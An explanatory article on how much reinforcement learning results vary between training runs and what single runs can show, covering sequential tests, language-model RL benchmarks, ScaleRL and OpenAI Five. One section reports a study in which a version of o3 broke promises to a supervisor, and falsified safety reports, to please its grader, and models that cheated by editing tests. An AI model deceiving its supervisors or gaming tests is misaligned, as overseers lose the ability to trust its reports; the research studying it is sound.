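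An ordinary test is not valid when researchers use it this way, because each look at the data is another chance of a false positive. If the scores are normally distributed and two methods are equally good, testing at 5% after every batch gives a false positive about 8% of the time with two looks and 14% with five. AdaStop avoids this by dividing the 5% among the planned looks. With six looks, the first uses a threshold of about 0.8%, which is also the lowest p-value that five runs of each method can produce. So in a comparison of two algorithms, AdaStop can stop after five runs of each only if every run of one beats every run of the other.

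Three to ten runs can distinguish algorithms often enough to be useful. On HalfCheetah, five runs were enough to separate SAC from each of three older algorithms. On Hopper, SAC beat DDPG and TRPO after ten runs, but there was still no detectable difference from PPO after all 30.

AdaStop saves the most runs when one algorithm is clearly better, and fewer when the comparison is moderately difficult. Mathieu and colleagues tested it on existing scores for SAC and another algorithm, TD3, on HalfCheetah. With up to five batches of four runs, it detected the difference 82% of the time and used 12 runs of each algorithm on average. Ordinary tests with a fixed number of runs needed 15 for a similar success rate.

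AdaStop handles one task at a time, so it can't yet identify which games in a suite need more runs. It can also falsely detect a difference between two algorithms that have the same average score but very different distributions. In a simulation where one algorithm's scores formed two clusters and the other's formed one, this happened in up to 9.5% of cases. When one algorithm did well in only a tenth of its runs, the error rate reached 20%. Mathieu and colleagues recommend allowing for at least 30 runs in total, even though most comparisons will stop earlier.

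With any method of this kind, a comparison that reaches the maximum number of runs without a result is undecided and does not show that the algorithms are equal. Because the test stops when the gap looks large, the measured gap also tends to be too large, so a researcher who needs its size should measure it again with new runs.

The same approach can save evaluation samples. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) uses sequential tests to compare trained robot controllers, which reduces the number of trials on the robot but not the number of training runs. It warns that adding trials to an ordinary test until the result is significant amounts to p-hacking.

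### Retraining a promising result before believing it

*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (Jain and Linares, 2026) describes an automated research system that tries each setting once and repeats only the best. A language model proposes changes to a training program, runs it and uses the results to choose the next change. The program trains spacecraft controllers to imitate an optimal solution rather than by reinforcement learning, but lucky seeds cause the same problem.

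The system measures noise by training with the original settings on ten seeds. After the search, it retrains the leading candidates with ten new seeds. It accepts a candidate only if the candidate's new average beats the original average by at least two run-to-run standard deviations. For the docking task described below, the candidate must also meet the safety requirements on every seed.

In the first task, a spacecraft had to reach a target and was scored on its final distance from the target. The original settings gave an average distance of 4.04 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.26, and the best of 57 search runs gave 0.094 metres. After retraining, the system chose a different configuration, with a smaller network, which averaged 0.101 metres.

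Retraining made a bigger difference in the second task, which was to dock without entering a forbidden zone. The best single run had a penalty score of 0.33, where lower is better. With ten new seeds, the same configuration averaged 0.61, and its results varied widely. Another candidate averaged 0.38 with much less variation, so the system chose that one. Without the extra runs, it would have chosen the less reliable controller and reported a penalty just over half that controller's average.

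In the first task, 57 search runs, ten runs of the original settings and ten of each of two finalists make 87 runs. Training all 57 configurations ten times would have taken 570. (Neither figure includes the later runs that tested which changes mattered.)

The two-standard-deviation rule is strict. The difference between two averages of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.45 standard deviations, so a gain must exceed four standard errors to pass. Both results passed, by 15 and 5.2 standard deviations. But many improvements in reinforcement learning papers are smaller than one standard deviation and would normally fail this test even if they were real. A team looking for small gains would need a lower threshold and more runs of each finalist.

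Retraining also can't show whether the search would succeed again. Jain and Linares ran the research system once on each task and acknowledge that they don't know how much its results would vary if they repeated the whole search.

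## How much do results vary when reinforcement learning trains a language model?

Researchers who train a language model several times with the same reinforcement learning recipe mostly report standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.5 points between runs. There are large exceptions, such as a recipe that taught a model a new action almost perfectly in some runs and not at all in others. Testing also adds variation, and on short tests it can add more than training does.

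### Testing nine models twenty times

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* measures how much a model's test scores vary without retraining. The researchers gave nine finished models, each with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the same mathematics tests 20 times, changing only the seed that controls how the model picks its words. The tests were the AIME 2024 competition (30 questions), AMC 2023 (40 questions) and MATH500 (500 questions).

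The paper describes standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between rounds of testing, but its main results table lists only 3 to 8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter models on AIME 2024. The lower figures are more plausible, because chance can't produce a standard deviation above about 9 points when a model gives one independent answer to each of 30 questions. The 15 may be the gap between the best and worst rounds. Even with a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two models tested once each has a standard deviation of about 7 points.

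Other testing choices also affect scores. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, changed accuracy by up to 15 points. The same model's scores differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even when averaged over several seeds. Papers that tested on AIME 2024 used between 1 and 64 answers per question. The researchers recommend running small benchmarks at least ten times.

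They then retested published models under standard conditions. Many groups had applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model already trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The table shows average scores over ten rounds of testing.

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, the starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 |
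| L1, two versions | 24.4–27.7 | 21.0–22.3 |
| Open-RS, three versions | 28.9–31.3 | 21.3–24.7 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 |

Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the retest found no significant gain. L1 did not improve either, which is unsurprising because its developers wanted shorter answers. The paper concludes that only DeepScaleR was significantly better across benchmarks, and that FastCuRL and II-Thought improved on AIME 2024 but not significantly on AIME 2025. That conclusion may be too harsh on FastCuRL, which led by 4.7 points on AIME 2025 with a standard error of about 2. A lead of that size would normally count as significant in a single comparison, though with this many models and benchmarks a few such leads will appear by chance.

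Reinforcement learning helped more when the starting model had not already learned from a stronger one. Three training recipes raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 from 64.3% to between 76.5% and 79.4%, a gain far larger than the variation in testing. On AIME 2025, the three trained models scored between 7.8% and 10.7%, compared with 8.7% before training.

These results describe particular released models, and a second training run of the same recipe could have produced a better or worse one.

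More recent experiments have found gains too large to be noise from testing or training. In *MLToolBench*, a model with 35 billion parameters learned to use diagnostic tools on machine learning problems. After supervised training, it succeeded in 44.4% of attempts at tasks similar to its training tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to an average of 47.9% over three runs, and a new method that also rewards individual tool calls raised it to 68.7%. The disappointing results of 2025 therefore reflect the recipes that small groups were using more than reinforcement learning in general.

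### How far apart are repeated training runs?

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, compared three training runs of a model with 8 billion parameters on programming tasks. The runs started from the same model and differed only in small ways, such as the learning rate or the training step at which the final version was saved. If anything, these differences make the results vary slightly more than they would across exact repeats. All three runs used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts. The main run took about 46 hours on 24 GPUs, which is a lot of computing to repeat just to estimate the noise.

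The table lists their result with other measurements, some from papers discussed earlier. Each figure is the standard deviation between training runs, in percentage points.

| Source | Model and task | Training runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME problems solved at the first attempt | 3 per method | 0.2–0.6 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* | The same models, problems solved at least once in 256 attempts | 3 per method | 2.3–3.2 |
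| *MLToolBench* | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, machine learning tasks | 3 per method | 0.6–1.0 |
| Raoof and colleagues | 8-billion-parameter model, averages over agent benchmarks | 3 near-replicates | 0.8–1.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Agents that research questions | 3 | 1.0–1.5 |
| Jang and colleagues | SmolLM3, mathematics | 3 | 1.5 |
| Verma | One author's small-budget experiments | Not comparable | About 5 |

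If scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation of 1 point measured from three runs is compatible with a true value from 0.5 to 6 points. The estimates of 1 point or more therefore don't rule out a value as high as Verma's, though the smallest estimates, for first attempts at AIME problems, do rule it out. It is also unlikely that so many groups underestimated the noise that badly.

Researchers can also estimate σ by running many settings twice each. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics in 84 combinations of method, batch configuration and learning rate, with two seeds each (168 runs). If the spread is similar in all settings, the 84 pairs together give σ to within about 20%, and the same runs show how the settings affect the score.

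The method in that paper predicts which questions will produce a mix of right and wrong answers, because GRPO learns only from those. At its best setting it reached 42.9%, compared with 41.6% for choosing questions at random, each averaged over two runs. If σ were 0.8 points, toward the low end of the table, a 95% interval for this 1.3-point lead would run from about −0.3 to 2.9. The method also helped in seven of ten batch configurations, and its advantage grew with the number of answers generated per step, which is better evidence than the lead itself.

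### Why the estimates differ

The amount of variation depends partly on what the score averages over. Raoof and colleagues found that averages over several benchmarks varied by 2 points or less between runs, but on one of those benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0, their three runs scored 8.6%, 12.4% and 13.5%. Some of this variation is noise in testing. When they tested their main model twice, most benchmark scores changed by 0.3 to 3.7 points, and the score on a finance benchmark with 50 tasks changed by about 11 points.

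Even for the same models, the variation between runs depends on which score is used. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, the share of problems solved at the first attempt hardly varied between runs, because it averages 256 attempts at each of 90 problems. The share solved at least once in 256 attempts varied several times as much, because one lucky answer to a hard problem adds 1.1 points.

Some of the small standard deviations may also be partly luck. The three ordinary reinforcement learning runs in *MLToolBench* had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, with 250 test attempts per run. If those attempts were independent and equally difficult, chance in testing alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points. The model probably passes or fails most tasks consistently, which reduces this noise, but three runs can also have similar scores by chance.

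Most of these experiments repeat only the reinforcement learning, always from the same starting model, but earlier training can also vary. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. In the 68.7% run, the model failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. This was supervised training, so the figures don't directly measure the noise in reinforcement learning. But if a team started its reinforcement learning from that model, the unlucky seed would affect every later run, and repeating only the reinforcement learning would not reveal it.

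Even a rough noise estimate makes a table of single runs easier to read. Raoof and colleagues trained once on each of eight sources of tasks, and the average scores ranged from 14.1% to 21.7%. With a run-to-run standard deviation of about 1.1 points, eight equally good sources would typically span about 3 points, so the choice of source clearly mattered. The best source led the second by 4.3 points, and all three runs with the best source beat the second. Four sources in the middle scored between 15.1% and 15.6%, which is too close together to rank them.

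### Three batches of data and eight seeds

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, tried to find out where the variation comes from. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites from screenshots to correct specific mistakes. For example, on a copy of the freelance marketplace Fiverr, the model placed the right order and then kept clicking. On a copy of the job site Indeed, it misread the filter for remote jobs as already on and never clicked it. The score was the share of new screenshots on which the trained model took the correct action.

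For each of three mistakes, they collected three separate batches of training data and trained with the same eight seeds on each batch, which makes 24 runs. This design lets them split a run's score into four parts:

score = overall average + effect of the batch + effect of the seed + remainder.

The batch effect is what all eight runs on one batch share, and the seed effect is what the three runs with one seed share. The remainder is all other variation between runs. Testing the same trained model again gave the same score, so repeating the test added no variation. The last three columns are standard deviations in percentage points.

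| Mistake | Average score (%) | Batch of data | Seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing after the order (Fiverr) | 79 | 10 | 7 | 18 |
| Missing a form field (Shopify) | 72 | 10 | 6.5 | 13 |
| Ignoring the filter (Indeed) | 29 | 26 | 12 | 22 |

The seed accounted for at most 10% of the variance, but retraining can still give a very different result. On the Indeed task, retraining with an identical configuration gave a score of 5% the first time and 86% the second. The same seed number produces a different sequence of events on each batch of data, so there is little reason to expect it to be lucky every time, and most of the luck of an individual run is counted in the remainder of the variance. Together, the seed and the remainder give a run-to-run standard deviation of about 25 points for a fixed batch of data, and new data raises it to about 36.

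The batch of data accounted for 48% of the variance on the Indeed task, more than any other source, though three batches are too few to measure this share precisely. The result suggests that researchers who vary only the seed can miss much of the uncertainty. Sahu and Pandey also tried drawing smaller samples from one batch instead of collecting new batches. The measured spread fell from 36 to 18 points. None of the 24 runs failed badly, whereas three of ten runs on independent batches had scored below 10%.

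The scores on the Indeed task seem to form two groups, one near 9% and one near 80%, so the average describes neither. The evidence for two groups is suggestive. A test for more than one peak gave p = 0.38 with five runs and p = 0.07 with ten, neither below the usual 5% threshold, but a statistical model with two groups fit the ten scores much better than a model with one.

A single run had already misled Sahu and Pandey. In an earlier draft, they reported that the trained model clicked the filter on 0 of 14 screenshots, and concluded that training could not teach this action. They withdrew the claim after five new runs scored 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%.

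The researchers think the instability comes from the starting model, which chose the correct click in only 1.4% of samples. Training had to build up the action from almost nothing, which worked in only some runs. A second model, Fara-7B, learned the same click much more reliably. The measured variation also doesn't come purely from reinforcement learning, because training on the Fiverr and Indeed tasks combined GRPO with imitation of the correct action, and training on the Shopify task used imitation alone. On the Fiverr task, GRPO without imitation taught the model nothing in three runs, because the model never tried the correct action and so was never rewarded for it.

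Using the standard sample-size calculation, Sahu and Pandey estimate that it would take about 46 runs per task to distinguish the scores on the Shopify and Indeed tasks, which were 18 points apart in an earlier experiment with a standard deviation of about 30 points. Distinguishing two training methods with the same gap and spread would take just as many runs. Five runs or fewer were enough to show that training helped at all, because the untrained model almost never took the correct action.

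They also calculate that, with this much noise, a real improvement of 7.7 points would look like a loss in 33% to 44% of single-run comparisons. The 7.7 points come from another group's paper on a different benchmark, where the noise may be much lower. If σ were 1 point, as in several rows of the earlier table, an improvement of that size would almost never look like a loss. A general warning about single runs is therefore hard to apply without measuring σ on the specific task.

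### A lead that held up and one that did not

The Cue-GRPO experiment in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* shows that one claim from a training run can hold up better than another when researchers repeat the run. Standard GRPO gives every correct answer to a question the same credit, so if six correct answers use one approach and a seventh uses another, the common approach gets six times as much credit in total. Cue-GRPO sorts correct answers by signs of the approach, such as "Case 1" or a square root symbol, and gives more credit to each answer in a rare group. This is meant to preserve different ways of solving a problem, so it should help mainly when the model gets many attempts.

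The usual score for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For a problem with c correct answers among n attempts, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. The researchers calculated this for every AIME problem, with n = 256, and averaged the estimates. The table shows Cue-GRPO's lead over GRPO in points, with seed 42 as the main experiment.

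| Attempts allowed (k) | Seed 7 | Seed 42 | Seed 123 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| 16 | +0.4 | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| 64 | +1.1 | +2.1 | −0.1 |
| 128 | +2.1 | +3.0 | +0.6 |
| 256 | +3.4 | +4.4 | +2.3 |

Cue-GRPO scores higher than GRPO at k = 1 only in the main experiment, where seed 42 happened to give Cue-GRPO its best first-attempt score and GRPO its worst. The paper argues from this run that Cue-GRPO improves performance with many attempts without reducing it with few. The other two seeds suggest that performance with few attempts may be slightly lower.

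Cue-GRPO leads at k = 256 with all three seeds, and in every run the gap moves steadily in its favour from k = 16 onwards, as expected from the method's design. The pattern is similar in a single run with another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where Cue-GRPO leads by 3.4 points at k = 256 and trails by 0.1 at k = 1.

The evidence is still thin. If the two methods were equally good, one would still lead on all three seeds a quarter of the time. The leads are three, four and two problems out of 90. In the main experiment, Cue-GRPO solved eight problems that GRPO never solved, but only 12 of its 2,048 attempts at them were correct, so it might not solve all eight again if retested. GRPO's best run also solved more problems than two of the three Cue-GRPO runs.

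For the paper's ablations, the researchers trained both methods again with seed 42 and the same settings. Cue-GRPO led again, by 5.5 points at k = 128, but GRPO scored 37.8%, down from 41.7% in the main experiment. That 3.9-point difference between two nominally identical GRPO experiments is larger than Cue-GRPO's 3.0-point lead at k = 128 in the main experiment. Cue-GRPO probably does help when the model gets many attempts at a problem, but its advantage could easily be half or twice the reported size.

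### Can random rewards improve a model?

In 2025, some researchers reported that GRPO could make a language model better at mathematics even when the rewards were random. This was surprising because a random reward contains no information about which answers are correct. But in repeated runs, training with random rewards improved a model under one seed and harmed it under another.

Chance alone could explain why a model scores higher on a benchmark after a training run with random rewards. With such rewards, GRPO makes some answers more likely and others less likely at random. These changes would roughly cancel out over a very large number of answers, but a real run has too few, so the model drifts in a direction that depends on the seed. Some drifts will raise the score, especially if the model starts to use an answer format or a method it had already learned. There may also be a systematic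 effect, because GRPO limits how much one update can change the probability of each word, and this limit may favour answers that the model already tends to give. One run isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Over many seeds, a systematic effect should raise the average score, while drift alone should produce both gains and losses.

Random rewards can also serve as a control. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used them to check whether reinforcement learning had really fixed the Greek model's formatting errors. The share of answers that ignored the requested format fell from 24% to 2.5% with real rewards but stayed about the same with random ones, so further training alone does not explain the improvement. Confirming a smaller improvement would take several control runs, because a single run gives only one example of how far a model can drift.

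### Starting scores that are too low

Repeating the training doesn't correct an error in the starting model's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can solve 70% of a test, but a paper reports 60% because its test setup doesn't suit the model. If reinforcement learning raises the true score to 72% and the paper measures that correctly, it will report a gain of 12 points instead of 2. Ten more training runs would give roughly the same 12 points each time, and the small standard deviation would make the gain look reliable.

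Chandak and colleagues found discrepancies of this kind in published starting scores. The experiments in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* suggest how they can arise. Models trained to follow instructions scored lower when the researchers left out the usual prompt format. Scores also fell when a length limit cut off answers, and the papers the researchers surveyed used limits from about 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

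Reinforcement learning can appear to have taught a model mathematics when it has partly taught it to meet the test's formatting and length requirements. A model that learns to put its answer where the checking program looks for it, or to finish within the length limit, will score higher without solving any new problems. These improvements are useful to someone who needs answers in that format, but a better prompt or a higher limit might achieve the same gains without any training. Testing the starting model with its own best prompt and settings costs far less than another training run.

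## What can a single run show?

A single training run can show that something is possible and, with enough testing, how good the resulting agent or model is. It can't show how reliably the recipe works, and it can show that one recipe beats another only if the gap is large compared with the run-to-run standard deviation, σ.

| Claim | Is one run enough? |
|---|---|
| Training can produce a system that does X | Yes, if the test is sound |
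| This trained system does X in 90% of attempts | Yes, with enough test attempts |
| Training cannot produce a system that does X | No, because another run might succeed |
| The recipe usually produces a system that does X | No |
| The recipe beats another recipe | Only if the gap is several times σ, and σ comes from other runs |
| One component is responsible for the success | No, it takes at least one more run without that component |

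Suppose a recipe succeeds in a fixed share of runs. If that share were below 5%, a single run would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding, so one success rules out only those rates at the usual 5% significance level. Similarly, one failure rules out only success rates above 95%. A recipe that works 10% of the time and one that works 90% of the time are both compatible with either result. Sahu and Pandey had to withdraw their claim that training could not teach a model to click a filter because it rested on one failed run.

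With one run of each recipe, the gap between the two scores must exceed about 2.8σ to be significant at the 5% level. Some gaps are far larger, such as the new method's 21-point lead in *MLToolBench*, where σ was roughly 1 point.

### OpenAI Five

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, made about 20,000 decisions for each of its characters in a game of about 45 minutes. It learned mostly by playing against itself, from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes those ten months as a single training run. The run used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day.

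On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to none. This showed that it could beat a champion team, at least in a restricted version of the game with 17 of its 117 characters and without a few items. The result was weak evidence that OpenAI Five was the stronger side. If the teams were evenly matched, OpenAI Five would win 2–0 a quarter of the time, and two wins out of two only rule out a winning chance below 22% in each game.

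A few days later, OpenAI let the public play against the system, which won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Treating the games as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 99.2% to 99.6%, far narrower than the match against OG could give.

Human players abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games that the system won, sometimes before the game had properly begun. Without those games, the system's share of wins is 99.0%. The games were also not independent. The system's 42 losses came from only 29 teams, so some teams won more than once and may have found a weakness they could use again. At one point, the paper gives 99.4% as the share of human players defeated, but that is the share of games won. The share of teams that never beat the system is similar, at 99.1%. Even with these complications, the results show that this particular agent could beat almost anyone who played it. OpenAI didn't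 need a second training run to establish that, but another 7,257 games would not have shown how a second run would turn out.

### Changing the recipe during the run

It is hard to say what would count as a second run of OpenAI Five. During the ten months, the team changed the rewards, the information the agent received and the neural network, and the publisher released new versions of the game. Starting again after each change would have been too expensive. Instead, the team used techniques they call surgery to convert the old network into one that fit the new setup and played equally well. In the simplest case, the new network must give every action the same probability as the old one in every situation. The team performed more than twenty surgeries, the last for a game update eight days before the match against OG.

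Many other attempts at surgery failed. The team also restarted training and went back to earlier versions of the agent, so 180 days of training took ten months. This is sensible engineering, but it means the team was selecting good outcomes within the run, since they could undo changes that went badly. The final result may therefore be better than a fixed recipe would usually achieve if left to run unattended.

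The run also can't show which parts of the system were necessary. Berner and colleagues say they set many details, including some large ones, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests, without full ablations. They tested a few settings in separate experiments, each about a week long and at an eighth of the scale of the later run described below. In one, using each piece of game data two or three times instead of once could halve the speed of learning.

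After the match, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch, using only the final version of the environment and the network. This run, which they named Rerun, took about 150 petaflop/s-days, or a fifth of the original computing. It reached a win rate of over 98% against the final OpenAI Five, and the team stopped it there while it was still improving. (The paper dates Rerun from 18 May to 12 June 2019 but also says that it took two months.)

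Rerun is good evidence that the result did not depend on the original run's complicated history, but it did not repeat the same training procedure. Even if we count it as a repeat, two successes in two runs only rule out success rates below 22%.

Berner and colleagues also conclude that surgery left OpenAI Five at a lower level than training from scratch could reach. This compares two methods with one run each. The conclusion is probably right, because a 98% win rate is a large gap, but nobody knows how far apart two Reruns would have finished. The original run used enough computing for five Reruns, though that option existed only in hindsight, since the ten months of work produced the final settings.

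### Failed runs that nobody reports

One successful run rules out success rates below 5% only if the team would also have reported a failure. Suppose a team will try a recipe up to ten times and publish as soon as one run works. A recipe with a success rate of 0.5% would still lead to a publication about 5% of the time. Verma describes the published record in reinforcement learning for language models as "the small fraction of runs that worked".

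A single run can show that something is possible. Even if OpenAI had abandoned nine earlier attempts at Dota 2, the tenth agent would still have beaten the world champions. A single run can also support a claim about the system it trained, as long as the team tests that system again after choosing it, as OpenAI did with the public games.

A single run is much weaker evidence for claims about a recipe's reliability. Khatri and colleagues, whose large study of reinforcement learning for language models is discussed below, are unusually open about failures. They report that runs with an algorithm called GSPO diverged more than once, with performance dropping suddenly midway through training. They could rescue a model with 8 billion parameters by restarting from an earlier saved version, but a larger model remained unstable after repeated restarts. If they had reported only a rescued run of the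 smaller model, GSPO would have looked as dependable as its rivals.

### A model that breaks its promise

In AI safety, even a single appearance of a behaviour can matter a great deal. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI studied whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader, the program that scores its answers, instead of its users or developers. They examined saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

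They fine-tuned copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For some copies, the documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and for others they claimed the reverse. The researchers then gave the models a programming task that required a restricted tool. To get access, a model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. The table shows how often the models broke that promise.

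| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts, so chance in testing could move it by at most 6 points. The late version's honesty clearly depended on what it believed the grader wanted, and a similar gap appeared in a second task about falsifying safety reports. One training run is enough to show that reinforcement learning can produce such a model. A company about to release a model most urgently needs to know how that model behaves, which it can learn from more testing.

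There is much less evidence that more reinforcement learning generally makes models behave this way. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the upward trend comes from a single reinforcement learning run of one model family. On a larger set of programming tests, they calculate a probability of 1.000 that the model's preference for the grader rose between the early and late versions. That figure accounts for chance in the test results but not for differences between training runs, because all the saved versions come from the same run.

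Results from two other models offer some support. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained both with reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and both had learned to cheat outright by editing the tests. On one measure of coding style, the grader's influence rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other. The change is in the same direction as in the o3 experiment, but the cheating means these results don't replicate it.

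The researchers did repeat one part of their method, the fine-tuning on invented documents that they use to take measurements. They ran it five times on a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, with a different sample of documents each time. The resulting copies used a particular coding style in 82% to 86% of their answers. The researchers tested each copy on 200 to 245 answers, and chance in testing alone would typically produce a range of about 6 points, so the fine-tuning added no measurable variation. The true variation may be larger, because the five samples shared most of their documents and the experiment used an earlier version of the method. But it would have to be many times larger to explain the 78-point gap in the late version of o3. It is still unknown how much that gap would change if OpenAI repeated the reinforcement learning.

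In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up or stay silent in a group conversation. They ran the reinforcement learning three times with each of two rewards. The accuracy reward counted only correct decisions, and the other added a bonus if the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. They then checked how the models used their reasoning. Every run gave a statistically significant effect, but with the accuracy reward the effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. A team that trained only one model could therefore have reported a significant effect in either direction. The variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two rewards.

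A reassuring result is even harder to generalise. If one run produces a model without a dangerous behaviour, the same recipe could still produce the behaviour in most other runs. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 26% after ten runs with no bad outcomes, and it takes 59 such runs to rule out a rate above 5%. Training a large model 59 times is impractical, so developers have to test each new model separately.

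### Predicting a long run from its beginning

Khatri and colleagues tried to get more information out of single runs by studying the whole learning curve. Their study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, they measured the pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, with 16 answers to each. They found that the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

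R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

C is the computing used so far, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the asymptote, the pass rate that training would approach as C grew without limit and the denominator approached 1. C_mid is the amount of computing at which the model has made half of its total gain, because the denominator is 2 when C equals C_mid. B sets how steeply the curve rises, and Khatri and colleagues treat it as a measure of efficiency.

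The researchers used these curves to develop ScaleRL, a recipe that combines existing techniques. The table gives the fitted values for three versions of the recipe. The last column follows from the formula.

| Version of ScaleRL | A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Share of total gain by 16,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 97% |
| Longer answers | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 66% |
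| Larger batches | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 66% |

At 16,000 GPU-hours, the standard version has the highest pass rate of the three, but it has almost stopped improving, while the other two are still rising and will eventually overtake it. For larger batches, the fitted curves cross between 20,000 and 60,000 GPU-hours, depending on the starting pass rate. Khatri and colleagues found several cases like this, in which the method that looked better on a small budget had the lower asymptote.

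The best argument for spending a budget on one long run instead of many short ones is that the ranking of methods can change with scale. Repeating a short experiment ten times reduces the noise, but if the ranking later changes, the repeats make researchers more confident in the wrong answer. Fitting a curve is meant to avoid this problem by letting researchers compare predicted asymptotes instead of current scores. It works less well if the run is too short. After 8,000 GPU-hours, the version with larger batches had made only 37% of its gain, and data from that early part of the curve is weak evidence of where it will level off.

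### Three runs and a margin of 0.02

Khatri and colleagues trained the standard version of ScaleRL three times to find out how much the asymptote, A, varies by chance. Its fitted value varied by at most ±0.015, which they rounded up to a margin of 0.02.

They then used this margin to interpret their ablations. They changed one component of ScaleRL at a time back to an older alternative and trained each variant once, for 16,000 GPU-hours. The seven variants they list all had asymptotes within the margin, so they concluded that these components mostly affect how quickly the model learns and hardly affect its final performance. Two more runs of each variant would have taken another 224,000 GPU-hours, about half as much as the entire study took.

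A margin from three runs is much better than no margin, but it is very uncertain. A spread of ±0.015 across three runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.015, but the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation goes from about 0.008 to 0.09, or 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. The margin could therefore be wider than necessary or so narrow that it is almost useless.

Even if σ is exactly 0.015, a margin of 0.02 is too narrow for comparing two single runs. Two equally good recipes would differ by more than 0.02 about a third of the time. A difference must exceed 0.042 to be significant at the 5% level. One of the study's changes, calculating the network's final layer with more precise numbers, had an effect well above that threshold, raising the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61 in an earlier version of the recipe. The rise from 0.610 to 0.645 with larger batches is below the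 threshold, but the model trained with larger batches also did better on separate benchmarks, which makes a real improvement more likely.

A difference within the margin is also weak evidence that two recipes are equal. If two single runs have asymptotes 0.02 apart, the true difference could be as large as 0.06. An ablation result within the margin therefore shows that removing the component does not drastically reduce performance, but the component could still add several points.

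Another problem is that the researchers apply a margin from one recipe to others. Changing a recipe can change how much its results vary, as in Verma's comparison of 4-bit and 16-bit models. The GSPO runs that diverged are a more extreme example, since a margin of 0.02 could not describe their variation.

The study gives no margin of error for its conclusions about efficiency. Khatri and colleagues say that the error in B is difficult to estimate because it may differ between algorithms. They still use B to rank the ablations. For example, B is 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 for a variant that uses DAPO's loss function. In another experiment, they varied the number of answers per question between 8 and 32. B ranged from 1.92 to 2.44, and they describe the curves as essentially unchanged. The two cases are not quite comparable, because the ablation curves were first given the same asymptote, which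 should make B more stable. But if a range of about 0.5 can mean no real change, a difference of 0.24 between two single runs needs more support.

The single runs are more convincing as evidence of stability. About 18 runs finished without collapsing, counting the three repeats, the seven ablations and the eight other versions of ScaleRL for which the study gives fitted curves. If we treat them all as attempts at roughly the same recipe, they rule out a collapse rate above about 15%. Earlier recipes became unstable, the researchers' own baseline after about 3,500 GPU-hours and their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe after about 6,000.

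### The 100,000 GPU-hour run

In the study's largest experiment, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model once for 100,000 GPU-hours, with the larger batches. They fitted the curve to the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours and used it to predict the rest. The prediction was accurate. The fit to the first half gave an asymptote of 0.645, and a fit to the whole run gave 0.655. A power law, which researchers normally use for pre-training, wrongly predicted from the same first half that the model would eventually solve every problem.

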